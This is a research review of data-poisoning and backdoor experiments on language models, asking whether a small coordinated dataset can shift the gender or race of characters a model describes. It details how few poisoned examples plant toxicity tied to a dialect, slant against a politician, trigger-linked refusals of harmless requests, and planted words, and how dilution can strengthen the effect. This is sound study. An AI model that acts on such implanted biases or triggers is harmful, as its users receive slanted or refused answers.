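A small hostile dataset can make some kinds of output more biased. In published experiments, at most a few hundred hostile examples have made models more negative about a politician, made their replies to one dialect more toxic, and put a chosen word into most of their poems. But security researchers ran most of these experiments to learn what an attacker could do, and they chose target behaviors that are easy to detect. None of the experiments measured how many women and men appear in a model's stories about engineers or nurses.

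### Physicians relabelled as nurses

One experiment directly targeted the link between gender and occupation. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (2025), Pan, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to name a person's occupation from a short biography. One version of each model trained on 10,000 biographies with the correct occupations. The other version's training data also included 150 biographies of female physicians mislabeled "nurse".

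They tested both versions on other physicians' biographies, changing words such as "he" and "Mr." to see whether gender affected the answer. Their measure is

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{physician} \mid \text{male wording}) - P(\text{physician} \mid \text{female wording})$$

The mislabelled biographies widened the gap from 4 to 16 percentage points in Llama and from 2 to 8 in Gemma. They made up only about 1.5% of the training data, and the rest included correctly labelled biographies of female physicians.

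Both versions were fine-tuned, so the effects of fine-tuning in general can't explain the difference, but chance might. Pan and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, and another of their results suggests that the variation could be large. They used a text-similarity tool to pick out 100 suspicious examples, half of which were mislabelled, and retrained the models without them. That removed a third of the mislabelled biographies, yet Llama's gap grew from 16 to 28 points. They suggest that this happened because the tool also removed useful examples. If ordinary variation between runs caused this 12-point rise instead, it could also have caused the original rise, which was the same size.

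The training task is also the reverse of an occupation prompt. In training, the model reads about a woman and chooses a job, but when it writes a story about a physician, it is given the job and chooses a gender. Training on the first task may not affect the second, especially when the training answers are only a word long. Jiang and colleagues found that fine-tuning could nearly balance a model's direct answers about gender while leaving its stories almost unchanged.

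### A dialect as the trigger

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine tested African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, as a trigger that people use without knowing it. They paired prompts in the dialect with toxic replies based on ten racist stereotypes. They mixed 4 to 200 of these pairs into 4,000 or 15,000 ordinary examples from Dolly and fine-tuned several chat models on the mixture with LoRA.

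The cue is the dialect itself, which runs through the grammar and vocabulary of the whole prompt. To test whether the dialect made the difference, Abbas and colleagues also gave the models the same prompts in Standard American English. They rated the replies with Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity. The table shows the results for two sizes of Llama 3.2. AAE stands for African American English and SAE for Standard American English.

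| Poisoned examples | Clean examples, as printed | Poisoning rate | 1B, AAE | 1B, SAE | 3B, AAE | 3B, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3,800 | 0.10% | 1.01 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 40 | 3,960 | 1.00% | 7.99 | 1.79 | 3.42 | 1.21 |
| 200 | 3,996 | 5.00% | 23.84 | 11.50 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 0.33% | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 0.66% | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
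| 200 | 15,000 | 1.31% | 66.10 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

(Two of the clean counts look transposed. With 4 poisoned examples, 3,996 clean ones make 4,000, and with 200, 3,800 do.)

The 3B model's results don't support the paper's conclusion that even minimal exposure to poisoned data significantly raises toxicity for African American English. Its toxicity score was 5.30 with no poisoned examples, and four of its six poisoned versions scored lower. The score rose to 16.58 with 50 poisoned examples, fell to 1.45 with 100, and reached 35.07 in one version with 200 but only 2.43 in the other. The 1B model scored above its starting point every time, but the increase was less than half a point with 4 or 50 examples.

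Random variation probably explains much of this pattern. Abbas and colleagues report no repeated training runs and no error bars, and they may have tested only a small number of replies. They had GPT-4o check replies for stereotypes, and every percentage they report from that check is even, as it would be with 50 replies. If the toxicity test also used 50, and the scores are averages on a scale of 0 to 100, one extremely toxic reply would add about 2 points, so the difference between 5.30 and 1.45 could come from two replies.

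A shortage of replies can't explain the largest differences. With 200 poisoned examples in each dataset, the 1B model scored 23.84 after fine-tuning on the smaller dataset and 66.10 on the larger, more diluted one. The 3B model scored lower with the larger dataset. Dilution could explain the 3B result but not the 1B result, while variation between seeds might explain both.

It is also unclear whether the baseline model was fine-tuned. The table lists 4,000 clean examples in the row without poison, which suggests it was, but the text describes the clean models as pretrained. The difference matters because Hawkins and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Dolly alone made five of six small models more toxic. The 15,000-example dataset also has no poison-free version.

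Mistral 7B, one of the two other models, scored 0.99 on African American English with no poison, 5.51 with 4 poisoned examples, between 10 and 13 with 40 to 100, and 14.53 and 19.95 in the two versions with 200. This is the most regular pattern among the four models and the only good evidence that a handful of examples matters. The other, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, stayed below 1 until it received 200 examples, then scored 2.46 in one version and 24.10 in the other. Across all four models, seven of the eight versions with 200 poisoned examples were more toxic than their baselines, and six scored above 14. Two hundred examples therefore usually had an effect, but the evidence that four examples do is weak.

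The 1B model also gave more toxic replies to prompts without the dialect trigger. Its score on standard English rose from 0.30 to 11.50 at the 5% poisoning rate. A dataset that links a demographic shift to one cue might likewise change the gender and race of the people a model describes on ordinary prompts.

The GPT-4o check is useful because toxicity scores can miss a politely worded stereotype. It found stereotypes in 72% of the 3B model's replies at the 5% poisoning rate. For Mistral, however, the figure was 36% both with 4 poisoned examples and with 200 (the 5% rate). The tables for Mistral and Qwen include no results for the unpoisoned models, so there is no way to tell how many of these two models' stereotypes came from the poisoning.

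A model can also treat groups unequally by refusing requests about them. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh found that Llama 2 7B, trained on data that was 2% poisoned, refused 68% of harmless requests about the targeted topics and groups, including men.

### Turning a model against a politician

Sentiment steering means trying to change the opinion a model expresses about a named person or topic. It is closer to the demographic question in one respect, because the test prompts are ordinary questions with no code word or special style. Some researchers still call it a backdoor and treat the topic as the trigger, but by that standard the word "engineer" would be a trigger in the demographic case too. It is more useful to ask whether ordinary users would encounter the effect, and with sentiment steering they would whenever they asked about the topic.

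For their experiment on careless curation, Bowen and colleagues had Claude 3 write 150 questions about Joe Biden and answer them as a Fox News personality might. They kept 50 of the questions for the test. The number of hostile answers among the 5,000 examples ranged from 25 to 100.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all learned a significant bias against Biden. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were close to the maximum score. Among the 24 open-weight models also tested, larger models tended to learn the bias more strongly. This is good evidence that a hundred examples or fewer can change how a capable chat model writes about a subject when it answers new questions.

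However, the book passages in the rest of the dataset may have made the task easier. Each passage was split into a first part for the user's message and a second part for the model to produce, so the hostile answers were the only examples of a question followed by an answer. The models may have learned to answer questions in the voice of a partisan commentator, rather than to dislike Biden specifically. Testing the same models on questions about other politicians would help show which they learned. A normal fine-tuning dataset would also include thousands of neutral answers, which would counteract the influence of the hostile ones.

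Yan and colleagues deliberately tried sentiment steering, in an experiment that Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) describe and re-run in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. The training examples pair ordinary questions about a topic with slanted answers from a stronger model, GPT-4. They omit the instruction that made GPT-4 slant its answers.

Das and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B this way, and also with slanted answers that Llama 2 had written. Another language model rated how negative the results were on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13 on all three topics.

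| Topic | GPT-4's answers, 5% poisoned | GPT-4's answers, 100% | Llama's answers, 5% | Llama's answers, 50% | Llama's answers, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| OpenAI | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Abortion | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

With GPT-4's answers, poisoning 5% of the dataset had as much effect as poisoning all of it. With Llama's own answers, even poisoning 50% had almost no effect. Das and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of GPT-4's writing. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's answers worked just as well as GPT-4's when the dataset contained nothing else. The two methods also used different ordinary examples and may have used different training settings, so we can't tell what caused the difference. But two datasets with the same aim and the same poisoning rate can have completely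 different effects, so one failed attempt to change the gender or race of the engineers a model describes would not prove that a small dataset can't do it.

Preference training gave erratic results. With DPO, negativity towards Biden was 0.61 at a 5% poisoning rate, 0.32 at 50% and 0.43 at 100%. The results table doesn't show the spread between runs, so the higher negativity at 5% may be noise.

Positive steering had little measured effect. With GPT-4's answers and a 5% rate, the score for Biden fell only from 0.13 to 0.10. The scale measures negativity, so a neutral answer and a glowing one could both score close to zero, and the original model was already near the bottom.

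### One word or a whole category?

A model could learn to describe more female engineers either by calling every engineer Maria or by making engineers women and choosing among many names. People usually mean only the second when they talk about a demographic shift. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison.

The researchers fine-tuned 12 open-weight models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 10 poisoned ones. In the main test, the poisoned examples were poems written from a title. In *fixed* mode, every poisoned poem contained the same word or phrase, such as "Guatemala". In *category* mode, each contained any item from a list, such as any country in Central America. The targets were years, places, animals and people's names, and each poisoned poem mentioned its target either once or five times. They then asked the models for poems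 from 500 other titles, with no code word in the request, and counted how many poems contained the fixed word or anything on the list.

Averaged over all models and versions, 38.8% of the poems used the target words. 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% in their most vulnerable version, and the highest rate was 91.5%. In unrelated tasks, the fine-tuned models used the target words in only 0.47% of outputs on average.

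Category mode worked very well for years and badly for names. These are the results when each poisoned poem contained five mentions:

| Category | Items on the list | Different items in the poisoned poems | Different items in a model's poems | Of those, new items | Poems containing a listed item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 56 | 7 | 39 | 32 | 77.9% |
| Places | 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 59.4% |
| Animals | 22 | 3 | 12 | 9 | 51.4% |
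| Names | 86 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 12.7% |

The training data contained only seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, so they had learned to put years into poems more generally. They mostly repeated the two or three names in their training data, such as Bruno Mars and Shawn Mendes. A single fixed name worked much better, appearing in 50.4% of poems. Taken at face value, this suggests that ten stories about female engineers would be more likely to make a model repeat a few names than to change the gender of the engineers it describes in general.

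Gender may be easier to learn than this list of names, though, because every model already distinguishes women from men and a story about a woman repeats "she" and "her" many times. Repetition had a large effect in these experiments, where going from one mention to five raised the average success rate from 26.0% to 57.7% in fixed mode and from 21.1% to 50.4% in category mode.

The target's position in the training poems also mattered. After training on 1,000-word poems that mentioned the target once, Qwen 2 7B included the fixed year in 13.2% of its outputs. The rate was 45.6% when the year appeared in the first fifth of the training poems. For the fixed place, the rate rose from 15.4% to 55.6%. Stories usually name the main character early, so a dataset meant to change characters' gender or race may benefit from the same effect.

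The benchmark is also an easier test than a demographic shift in other ways. A poem counts as a success if it mentions a year anywhere, whereas a female engineer has to replace a male one as the main character. Poems also seldom have an established year that the model must override. Finally, the success rates don't account for how often the original models would mention the target in a poem. Sun and colleagues checked that those models never used the target words in the unrelated tasks, but their rates for poems would be a better comparison, because one fixed target was "birds", which many poems would mention anyway.

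The average success rate also varied by task, from 38.8% for poems to 22.0% for stories that expanded a summary and 12.3% for stories built around given facts. Sun and colleagues link this to how much the prompt leaves open. The poem titles averaged three words, while the facts averaged 56. "Write a short story about an engineer" asks for a story, but it is closer to the poem task in how much it leaves open.

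Unlike the dialect experiment, this one repeated training, using three seeds for each of three models. Changing the seed also changed the sample of training examples. For a given model, target and mode, the success rate typically varied by about 5 points between seeds, but for a fixed name in Gemma 2 9B the standard deviation was 16 points. The ranking of the methods stayed the same. The earlier sample-size calculation also assumed a 5-point spread for the share of women, though the two outcomes may not vary to the same degree.

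The training method had a bigger effect than anything else Sun and colleagues varied. Across three models, the success rate averaged 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. They suggest that full fine-tuning spreads the poisoned signal over too many weights. However, they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning and did not test the two methods at a range of rates. Whatever the reason for the difference, a shift that appears with LoRA may be much weaker with full fine-tuning on the same data.

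### Gender and race in image models

Research on backdoors in image generators is closer to this question, because these backdoors change the gender or race of a worker when the prompt specifies neither. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Naseh, Roh and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion on 400 poisoned images for each target, along with ordinary images. The poisoned captions contained two trigger words but did not mention the person's gender or race. With "professor" and "cinematic" both in the prompt, 68.5% of the altered model's images showed a female professor, compared with 8.6% for the clean model. With "doctor" and "reading", 80.8% showed a dark-skinned doctor, compared with 18.2%. These figures come from 6,000 images per model, made from 300 varied prompts. The ordinary training images included some for each trigger word alone, to confine the effect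 to the pair, but this only partly worked. With only one trigger word, the average rate was 48.8% for female professors and 32.6% for dark-skinned doctors, compared with 15.3% and 13.2% for the clean models. With neither word, the rates hardly changed. The one-word figures average over prompts with "professor" and prompts with "cinematic", so they don't show how often an ordinary request for a professor would produce a woman.

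### Which experiments come closest?

An ideal experiment would give the model ordinary occupation prompts, let it write freely, and count the people it described by gender or race. The table ranks the experiments with hostile datasets by how close they come to this.

| Rank | Experiment | Ordinary prompts? | Free writing? | Gender or race of the people described? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sun and colleagues, category mode | Yes | Yes | No, but one category is names |
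| 2 | Pan and colleagues | Yes | No, names an occupation | Indirectly, since gender is given and the job is chosen |
| 3 | Naseh and colleagues | Only partly | No, images | Yes |
| 4 | Bowen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, opinion of a real person |
| 5 | Das and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, opinions on three topics |
| 6 | Abbas and colleagues | No, dialect cue | Yes | No, toxicity and stereotypes |
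| 7 | Al Mamun and colleagues | Yes | No, refusals | No |

PoisonForge comes first because it tests long-form text and changes a detail that the prompt leaves open. Its weak result for names is also a reason not to assume that a few examples will generalize. The biography and image experiments could reasonably swap second and third place. The biography experiment uses language models and needs no cue, but a one-word answer may reveal little about stories. The image experiment measures the relevant outcome, but not in a language model.

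Bowen and colleagues rank above Das and colleagues because they tested more capable models and show more clearly how few examples can be enough. The dialect experiment ranks lower because its intended effect depends on how the user writes and its results are erratic.

PoisonForge would need only modest changes to test this report's question. It would use stories about engineers instead of poems, with female characters as the category, and measure the share of women before and after training. Each of its LoRA runs took about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip. At that speed, the 96 training runs in the minimum design described earlier would take about 48 hours on one chip.

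## How do the number of examples, their share of the data and their coordination matter?

Imagine a model that learns only frequencies, so that its engineers are women exactly as often as the engineers in its training texts. It sees 1,000 clean texts about engineers, 300 of them about women, and 100 coordinated texts, all about women. The share of women rises from 30% to 36% (400 of 1,100). If there are only 10 clean texts about engineers, 3 of them about women, the same 100 coordinated texts raise the share to 94% (103 of 110). In general,

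$$\text{share of women} = \frac{np + k}{n + k}$$

where $n$ is the number of clean texts about engineers, $p$ is the share of women in them, and $k$ is the number of coordinated texts. Reaching 50% takes 400 coordinated texts against 1,000 clean ones, but only 4 against 10.

The only texts in the formula are those about the same prompt. Adding a million recipes to the first dataset would therefore cut the poisoning rate from 9% to 0.01% but leave the share of women at 36%.

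The calculation's largest omission is the vast number of texts about engineers in a chat model's pretraining data. One way to allow for them is to treat pretraining as an extra $n_0$ clean texts. Suppose the pretrained model describes 30% of engineers as women and the fine-tuning data contains no other texts about engineers. Then 100 coordinated texts would raise the share to 94% if $n_0$ is 10, to 65% if it is 100, and to 36% if it is 1,000. No published experiment appears to have measured $n_0$ for occupation prompts.

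The value of $n_0$ would also depend on the learning rate, because a higher rate gives the new texts more weight. In one fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The calculation also assumes that texts about one occupation have no effect on another and that every text has equal influence. The lighthouse stories in Olmo 3's output make the second assumption doubtful.

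### A near-constant number of documents

The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data comes from the same researchers, Souly and colleagues. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each consisted of the start of an ordinary document, a trigger, and several hundred random tokens.

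The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled. 100 documents were too few, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Results were similar when the researchers trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text.

The language-switching experiments needed less computation because they continued pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were in the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update of the weights. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

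Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained to comply with harmful requests only if the prompt contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples were needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained to switch to German, needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at dataset sizes of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. A formula fitted to these results implies that a hundredfold larger dataset raises that number by only about 17%.

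### Does this carry over to occupation prompts?

The amount of other text probably matters when the fine-tuning examples describe engineers, although this is an inference, because no one seems to have tested it. Other text makes no difference for a trigger such as three invented Latin words, because it never contains them ($n = 0$ in the frequency formula), but it mentions engineers often, so $n$ is large.

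The design of the Llama experiment supports this reading. The clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of ordinary, harmless requests. The examples that competed most directly with the poisoned ones were harmful requests without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse, and Souly and colleagues always included equal numbers of the two. The experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated data hardly weakens a backdoor, but it doesn't show what happens when competing examples outnumber the poisoned ones.

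One of their follow-up experiments comes closer. They took GPT-3.5 Turbo models that already switched to German after the trigger and trained them on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, whereas tens of thousands of unrelated examples had barely reduced it. The comparison is imperfect because the contradicting examples came after the poisoned ones instead of alongside them.

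Better evidence comes from varying how common the trigger is. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used preference training to make models mention Tesla when a prompt ended with a trigger, always with a poisoning rate of 3%. With "SUDO" as the trigger, mentions of Tesla rose by 97 percentage points in Llama 3 8B and 99 in Qwen 1.5 14B. With "please", they rose by only 7 and 3 points. Clean prompts presumably contain "please" far more often than "SUDO", so competition would produce this difference. However, "think" worked fairly well as a trigger (57 and 88 points), and Fu and colleagues suggest instead that triggers work better when they don't fit their context.

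The results from ten poisoned poems, described in the previous section, also come from a setting with few competing examples. Sun and colleagues drew their 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 other tasks, so every poem in the fine-tuning data was poisoned. A dataset that already contained 500 ordinary poems would be a much harder test.

For occupation prompts, the number of coordinated stories needed probably grows with the number of other texts about the same job. Three datasets could test this. The last column does not account for pretraining.

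| Dataset | Coordinated stories | Other engineer stories | Unrelated texts | Poisoning rate | Women, by the frequency formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 9% | 94% |
| B | 100 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 94% |
| C | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 9% | 36% |

If only the number of coordinated stories matters, all three datasets should produce similar shifts. If the overall poisoning rate matters, A and C should match and B should be weaker. If competition matters, A and B should match and C should be weaker.

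### Evidence that the rate matters

Many experiments find larger effects at higher poisoning rates, but most of them, like the Biden experiment, use a fixed dataset size and so can't separate rates from numbers. Fu and colleagues varied the rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a line to the logarithm of how often a model mentioned the target after the trigger. For Tesla in Phi-2, a small model, the result was

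$$\log f = 93.94\,r - 7.22$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poisoning rate. Each extra percentage point of poisoning multiplies the frequency by about 2.6.

The experiment by Fu and colleagues is good evidence that more poisoned data has more effect, but weak evidence about the shape of the curve at low rates. They conclude that even a minimal amount can have a substantial effect, yet by their formula, going from no poison to a rate of 0.1% would raise the frequency only from 0.073% to 0.080%. The formula also can't hold over the whole range, because the version for "Trump" in Llama 3 8B gives frequencies above 100% once the poisoning rate passes about 2.7%.

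The effect of poison on a model's general quality is closer to a demographic shift in one respect, since it needs no trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text and compared each model with a clean one that had the same design, amount of text and training schedule. Perplexity on clean text rose gradually with the poisoning rate, roughly as a power law:

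$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the relative rise in perplexity, $\varepsilon$ is the share of corrupted tokens, and $C$ and $a$ are constants that depend on the model and how long it has trained. The amount of text was fixed here too.

The paper's theory suggests that if training responds smoothly to a small amount of poisoned data, the weights move in proportion to $\varepsilon$. A well-trained model is near the minimum of its loss curve, where the curve is flat, so the loss in quality should grow with $\varepsilon^2$. The share of women isn't at a minimum, so by the same reasoning it should shift in proportion to $\varepsilon$, as it does in the frequency formula when the coordinated set is small. But the exponents that Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers, so real training breaks at least one of these assumptions.

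### When dilution strengthens the effect

Clean data can make poisoned data more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned the original model, Qwen3 8B, on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and none of the others.

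A second experiment does not depend on the effect behind the German lists, in which a model picks up traits from another copy of itself. The researchers trained models to name birds, using obsolete 19th-century names when the prompt mentioned Michael. With 600 such examples alone, at most 10% of the answers to unrelated questions from Michael sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names for other users raised that share to 72% in Qwen3 8B.

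Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't reveal whether the unusual behaviour goes with the task or with the name. Clean examples of the same task, without the name, settle the question. A simple regression model captures this:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $L$ is how much of the trait appears when a prompt contains the name, $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ act like imaginary examples that tie the task and the name to the model's old behaviour, much as $n_0$ does for pretraining. With the paper's illustrative values ($a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an $L$ of 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%.

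Removing the names from all the prompts eliminated the effect, as did replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3 8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to show the effect.

A coordinated set about engineers has no code word, but the job itself could serve as one. Clean stories about teachers and plumbers might help the model link the change to engineers, while clean stories about engineers would weaken that link. This is speculative, because a story about a female engineer shows the trait openly, unlike a list of numbers. The possibility is still a reason to test a coordinated set in a realistic mixture as well as alone, since testing it alone could underestimate its effect.

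### Are larger models easier to shift?

The best-known early result on model size is mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models based on T5, an older language model, to treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. With 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of about 5,000, the model with 770 million parameters misclassified about 40% of negative texts that mentioned him, and the models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly all of them. Wan and colleagues also tried to make the models' answers useless. In that experiment, which Bowen and colleagues summarise, the largest model was the least affected.

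Bowen and colleagues tested the effect of model size more thoroughly, with models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the Biden experiment, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an average rise of about 0.09 in the bias score, if the regression used natural logarithms. The corresponding rise for compliance with harmful requests was about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Gemma 2 family, however, larger models were less affected.

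| Source | Models | Behaviour | Were larger models easier to shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 3, up to 11 billion parameters | Misjudging texts about James Bond | Yes |
| Wan and colleagues | The same 3 | Giving useless answers | No, the largest was harder |
| Bowen and colleagues | 24, up to 72 billion | Political slant, harmful answers, unsafe code | Yes on average, but not in Gemma 2, and not clearly for code |
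| Fu and colleagues | 22, up to 32 billion | Mentioning a target after a trigger | Mixed |
| Sun and colleagues | 12, up to 32 billion | Using planted words in poems and stories | No significant relationship |

Model size is a poor guide to how easily a model will shift. In Fu and colleagues' tests, mentions of the target rose by an average of 8 points in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, 78 in the 14-billion-parameter version and 54 in the 32-billion-parameter version. Differences in pretraining data between model families may matter more. A larger model might learn a demographic shift faster from a few stories but also have stronger associations to overcome, and none of these experiments separates the two effects.

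### A theory of coordinated contributors

So far the coordinated texts have come from a single source. If many people contribute data independently, their success also depends on how many take part and whether they follow the same plan. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) restates and extends Hardt and colleagues' 2023 theory of this problem, which is called algorithmic collective action.

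The theory concerns a company that trains a classifier, a program that assigns labels, on data from many people. A fraction $\alpha$ of them belong to a group. Each member adds an agreed signal to their data, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and gives it an agreed label. The group succeeds if the classifier assigns that label whenever it sees the signal. For a classifier that always picks the most common label for a given input, the success rate $S$ satisfies

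$$S \geq 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,u\,\Delta$$

where $u$ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal, and $\Delta$ is how much that data favours another label over the group's. (The full version includes a further term for imperfect classifiers.) If 0.5% of people take part, 0.1% of ordinary data contains the signal, and $\Delta$ is 0.9, the group succeeds at least 82% of the time. If the signal is ten times as common, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

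This is the frequency calculation in another form. The quantity $(1-\alpha)u/\alpha$ equals $n/k$, the number of clean texts with the signal divided by the number of coordinated texts. Among the clean texts about engineers, 70% are about men and 30% are about women, so $\Delta$ is 0.4. With 10 clean texts and 100 coordinated ones, success is at least 96%. With 1,000 clean texts, there is no guarantee of success unless there are more than 400 coordinated ones.

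A small coordinated dataset can shift a language model's output even when it is too small to change a classifier's. If a dataset has 300 texts about female engineers and 700 about male engineers, a classifier would label every engineer male, and adding 100 coordinated texts about women would not change that. A language model sampled at temperature 1 would go from describing women 30% of the time to 36%. At a temperature near zero, it would behave much more like the classifier, so a shift might appear suddenly as the coordinated set grows. Most results on collective action concern classifiers, so their success rates don't measure the share of women in generated stories.

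### Noise and rival groups

The mistakes that real groups make can weaken their effect on a model. Karan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict suitable careers from résumés. Members of a group were supposed to insert a particular character every 20 words, but some used the wrong character or put the right one in the wrong places. In some settings, these errors reduced the group's success from nearly 100% to below 60%.

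A group that contributed 0.25% of the data, with 10% of its members in error, did better than a group twice as large with 40% in error. The larger group still had more members who followed the plan correctly (0.30% of the data compared with 0.225%), so the mistaken contributions apparently did some harm.

The frequency formula shows when this could happen with stories about engineers. Suppose that mistaken contributors write about men instead of women. A group of 100 with a 10% error rate contributes 90 stories about women and 10 about men, and a group of 200 with a 40% error rate contributes 120 about women and 80 about men.

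| Clean texts about engineers | Women after 100 texts, 10% in error | Women after 200 texts, 40% in error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35.5% | 35.0% |
| 10 | 85% | 59% |

The two groups do about equally well when there is plenty of competing text, but the larger group does far worse when there is little, because texts that are 60% about women can't push the share of women above 60%. The kind of error matters as well as its frequency. If the mistaken contributors wrote about something irrelevant instead, their texts would have no effect and the larger group would do better in both cases.

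Groups can also work against each other. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several groups that influence the same classifier. For each input, a group succeeds if its examples outweigh the support for any competing label from other groups and ordinary data. Groups that attach the same label to the same signal combine their influence, while groups that use unrelated signals rely only on their own members. Equal-sized groups that attach different labels to the same signal remove each other's guarantees of success.

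In simulations where four groups of similar size together supplied 40% of the data, the average guaranteed success rate was 97% when the groups shared a target label and close to zero when they chose different labels. The guarantees also held in 118 of 120 tests with real classifiers trained on synthetic and US census data.

Battiloro and colleagues also describe why planting a new association is easier than erasing an existing one, which fits the difference between triggers and occupation prompts. A group planting an association can choose a rare signal that almost no ordinary data conflicts with, while a group erasing one has to overcome all the ordinary data that supports it. Making engineers more often female is closer to erasing an association.

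Two rival groups that add equal numbers of examples would probably move a language model towards parity, even though neither intends to. In a classifier, their effects can cancel out. Suppose one group adds 100 stories about female engineers and another adds 100 about male engineers. With 1,000 clean texts, the frequency formula gives 33% women, compared with 30% if neither group had taken part. With 10 clean texts, it gives 49%.

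## Does the shift spread to occupations and groups the examples never mention?

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on fifty biographies of female engineers, and the share of women among the engineers it describes rises from 30% to 60%. The biographies never mention plumbers, nurses or anyone's race. The model's stories about plumbers might stay the same, or they might change too if it learned something broader than a fact about engineers.

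| Outcome | Engineers | Software developers | Plumbers | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 30% | 35% | 5% | 90% |
| No spread | 60% | 35% | 5% | 90% |
| Spread to similar jobs | 60% | 55% | 5% | 90% |
| General change: more women everywhere | 60% | 65% | 16% | 97% |
| General change: characters defy stereotypes | 60% | 65% | 16% | 72% |

Both versions of a general change shift the odds by a factor of 3.5 in every job. The fifty biographies fit both versions equally well, so finding out which one the model learned requires testing it on jobs such as nursing.

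No published study appears to have measured whether the shift spreads to occupations and groups the examples never mention. The closest evidence is about models' opinions and conduct, so applying it to the gender of characters is an inference.

### From economics to criminal justice

Political opinions can spread from a small, harmless-looking dataset. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) took 200 questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each. The answers sounded academic and avoided parties and politicians. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, then asked the models about ten other subjects, including criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. A language model scored the political lean of each answer on a scale whose endpoints are 1 apart.

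The right-leaning answers moved the model 0.186 to the right on average, and the left-leaning ones moved it 0.168 to the left. Smaller and more practical datasets had similar effects. Two sets of 62 business and finance answers moved the model 0.135 to the right and 0.131 to the left. Fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the voice of a diversity-minded consultant, moved it 0.152 to the left.

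Training on the balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, so the figure of 0.186 probably includes some drift that the right-leaning slant did not cause. The gap of 0.354 between the right-trained and left-trained models avoids this problem. Answers to questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely moved. The study lists one fine-tuned model per dataset, so it does not measure variation between seeds, but three pairs of economics datasets all produced shifts in the expected directions.

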